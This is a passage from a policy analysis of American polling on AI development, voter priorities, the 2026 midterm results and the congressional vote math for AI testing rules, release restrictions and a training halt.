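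### What voters said, and what the pollsters asked

Poll results on AI depend heavily on the question asked. In January 2024, the polling company Verasight gave respondents an argument for slowing AI development and one for speeding it up. Its *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% leaned towards slowing it and 24% towards speeding it up. In Verasight's September 2026 survey, 63% wanted to slow AI and 5% wanted to accelerate it. If Verasight asked in a comparable way both times, support for going faster fell by about four-fifths in under three years.

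Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that in August 2025, 67% favoured a pause, a higher figure for a more drastic step. But respondents were told that "some experts" had proposed the pause, that it would be temporary and that it was tied to stronger regulation, all of which make it easier to accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September 2026 Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, so a senator could honestly cite one poll for a halt and the other against it.

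In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, offered voters pairs of policies to choose from. Voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative, though no regulation at all is the easiest alternative to beat. They also wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control, and the margins held across party lines.

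| Poll | What people had to judge | Result | Difference by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Too quickly: 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards or no regulation for the most advanced AI | 78% to 14% | — |
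| Politico, September 2026 (Hashim and colleagues) | The risk that AI "will destroy humanity" | 63% at least moderate | "Almost certain": 17% of both Trump and Harris voters |
| Poll of the electorate, September 2026 (Hashim and colleagues) | Slowing AI to make it safe, "even if that means China gets ahead of us" | 60% agreed | Not reported |

The question about China is the most relevant to Trump's argument because it includes the drawback that he and Speaker Mike Johnson stress. Most people accepted that drawback. AP-NORC also asked what the government should prioritise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. Supporters of the two parties gave similar answers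 about human control but differed more over foreign competition.

Most people also seem to believe the industry's warnings. In one of the September polls, 60% thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". That doesn't mean they trust the companies to deal with those dangers. Just Capital (2026), which studies what the public wants from business, found in August that 55% of Americans would trust AI models more if there were a pause. Among people who used AI a few times a week, 78% supported a pause, so support isn't limited to people who avoid the technology.

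Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Most respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, by 67% to 31%.

### How much voters care

A large majority has little effect on a senator if voters don't choose candidates based on the issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compiled polling on this just before the midterms. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote, while 22% named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% named AI as the country's most important problem. In September, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd among voters' issues, roughly level with crime.

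Campaigns treated AI as more important than that. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public guidance for almost half of the key races, and technology ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising. Some of this was about electricity bills and jobs, which an insider's warning about uncontrollable AI doesn't address. Politicians could respond to voters with those concerns by restricting data centres without restricting frontier models.

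A small group of voters can still have influence if it chooses candidates based on a single issue, as gun owners have shown for decades. It isn't clear that AI safety has such a group yet.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also won at least 51 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' election-night report, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). The next morning, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that they might reach 56.

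Sources disagree about whether AI helped them win. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and the polls on voters' priorities support his view. But new members who believe that anxiety about AI helped elect them may act on that belief even if it is wrong.

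The number of seats each party holds matters more than the explanation. A bill needs a simple majority in the House and usually 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. The president can sign it or veto it. If the president does neither, it becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, provided Congress is in session. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table assumes that everyone votes and that all Democrats and the independents who caucus with them vote yes.

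| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| Pass the Senate | 60 | 9 if Democrats hold 51 seats; 4 if they hold 56 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 32 if Democrats hold 258 seats |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 16 if Democrats hold 51 seats; 11 if they hold 56 |

Thirty-two Republicans would be about 18% of the party's House members. In the Senate, the override would need a quarter of Republicans in the better case for Democrats and a third in the worse one. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one, so losing Democratic votes over preemption would make the override harder.

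Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill in January 2021. That override suggests Congress could pass AI rules as part of a defence bill. To block a testing requirement in the bill, Trump would have to veto all of it, and many Republicans would be reluctant to support the veto.

Hashim is more optimistic. He expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Trahan and Obernolte's draft, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He argues that defeat will free Republicans to oppose Trump, that AI companies will resist less, and that Trump might sign the bill. The first point is plausible, and so is finding the four Republican senators the bill would need, since Hawley, Cruz and John Thune have all worked on bills with binding rules. But Cruz and Thune's draft would override state laws, so winning their votes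 could lose some Democratic ones. If Democrats hold only 51 seats, the bill would need nine Republicans, who would be much harder to find.

There is less evidence for the prediction about Trump. He wrote in September that AI would not be stopped during his term. He can also respond without signing anything, because in October the White House set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

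### What Congress could deliver after another warning

If another researcher resigned in March 2027 with a warning like Coxon's, the new Congress would almost certainly hold hearings. Committees can call witnesses and subpoena documents without the support of 60 senators or the president, and Representative Greg Casar promised before the election that Democrats would call in the heads of AI companies. Lieu had also privately proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties.

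Hearings would change what an insider can achieve, even though they don't restrict anyone by themselves. In September 2026 Republicans controlled the subpoenas, so if an employee said that executives had ignored test results, no committee was likely to demand those results. A Democratic chair could demand them, which would help with claims about a company's conduct much more than with claims about control. A company that refused to comply could still cause long delays, because criminal enforcement of a congressional subpoena depends on Trump's Justice Department.

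Testing rules are the strongest response with a reasonable chance of becoming law. Hawley and most of the Democrats who have published plans support them, voters prefer mandatory standards to no regulation by a wide margin, and companies already submit models to CAISI. Congress could add the rules to a defence bill. A law in 2027 still looks somewhat less likely than not, because either Trump would have to change his mind or many Republicans would have to vote against him.

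Release restrictions face the same vote count, and Democrats might also object to them. They have seen the government use security powers against Anthropic, and a law that lets the Commerce Department block a model would give that decision to Trump's appointee until 2029. Trump may not object to the power as long as his officials hold it, since his administration restricted releases in June 2026. Democrats could require a court's approval or an independent board, but Trump would then have less reason to sign the bill. Congress is therefore more likely to require tests than to let officials block a model that fails them, although the leading bills would do both.

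A halt on training is very unlikely. It would need at least as many Republican votes as a testing law, and Sanders and Casar have not yet united Democrats behind it.

This judgement could change depending on how many Republican senators cosponsor a bill with binding rules, and on what Trump says about the danger. Sixteen Republicans would make a veto override realistic even if Democrats hold only 51 seats, but with two or three the outcome would depend on Trump. If he stopped calling the danger a hoax, Cohen's experiments suggest that many Republican voters would quickly follow him, and would probably sincerely believe they had weighed the facts. Republican concern could also fall if he keeps calling it one. Another AP-NORC poll with the same question would show whether the 54% is holding.

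The whistleblower bill is an early indicator that is easy to track. If a Democratic Congress can't pass a measure that Grassley and Hawley already support, a testing law has poor prospects. If the share of voters naming AI as the country's most important problem rose from 3% to 15%, members in safe seats would also have to start worrying about primaries. A halt would take much more, probably both visible harm that investigators traced to a model still in training and Republicans explicitly calling for a halt.
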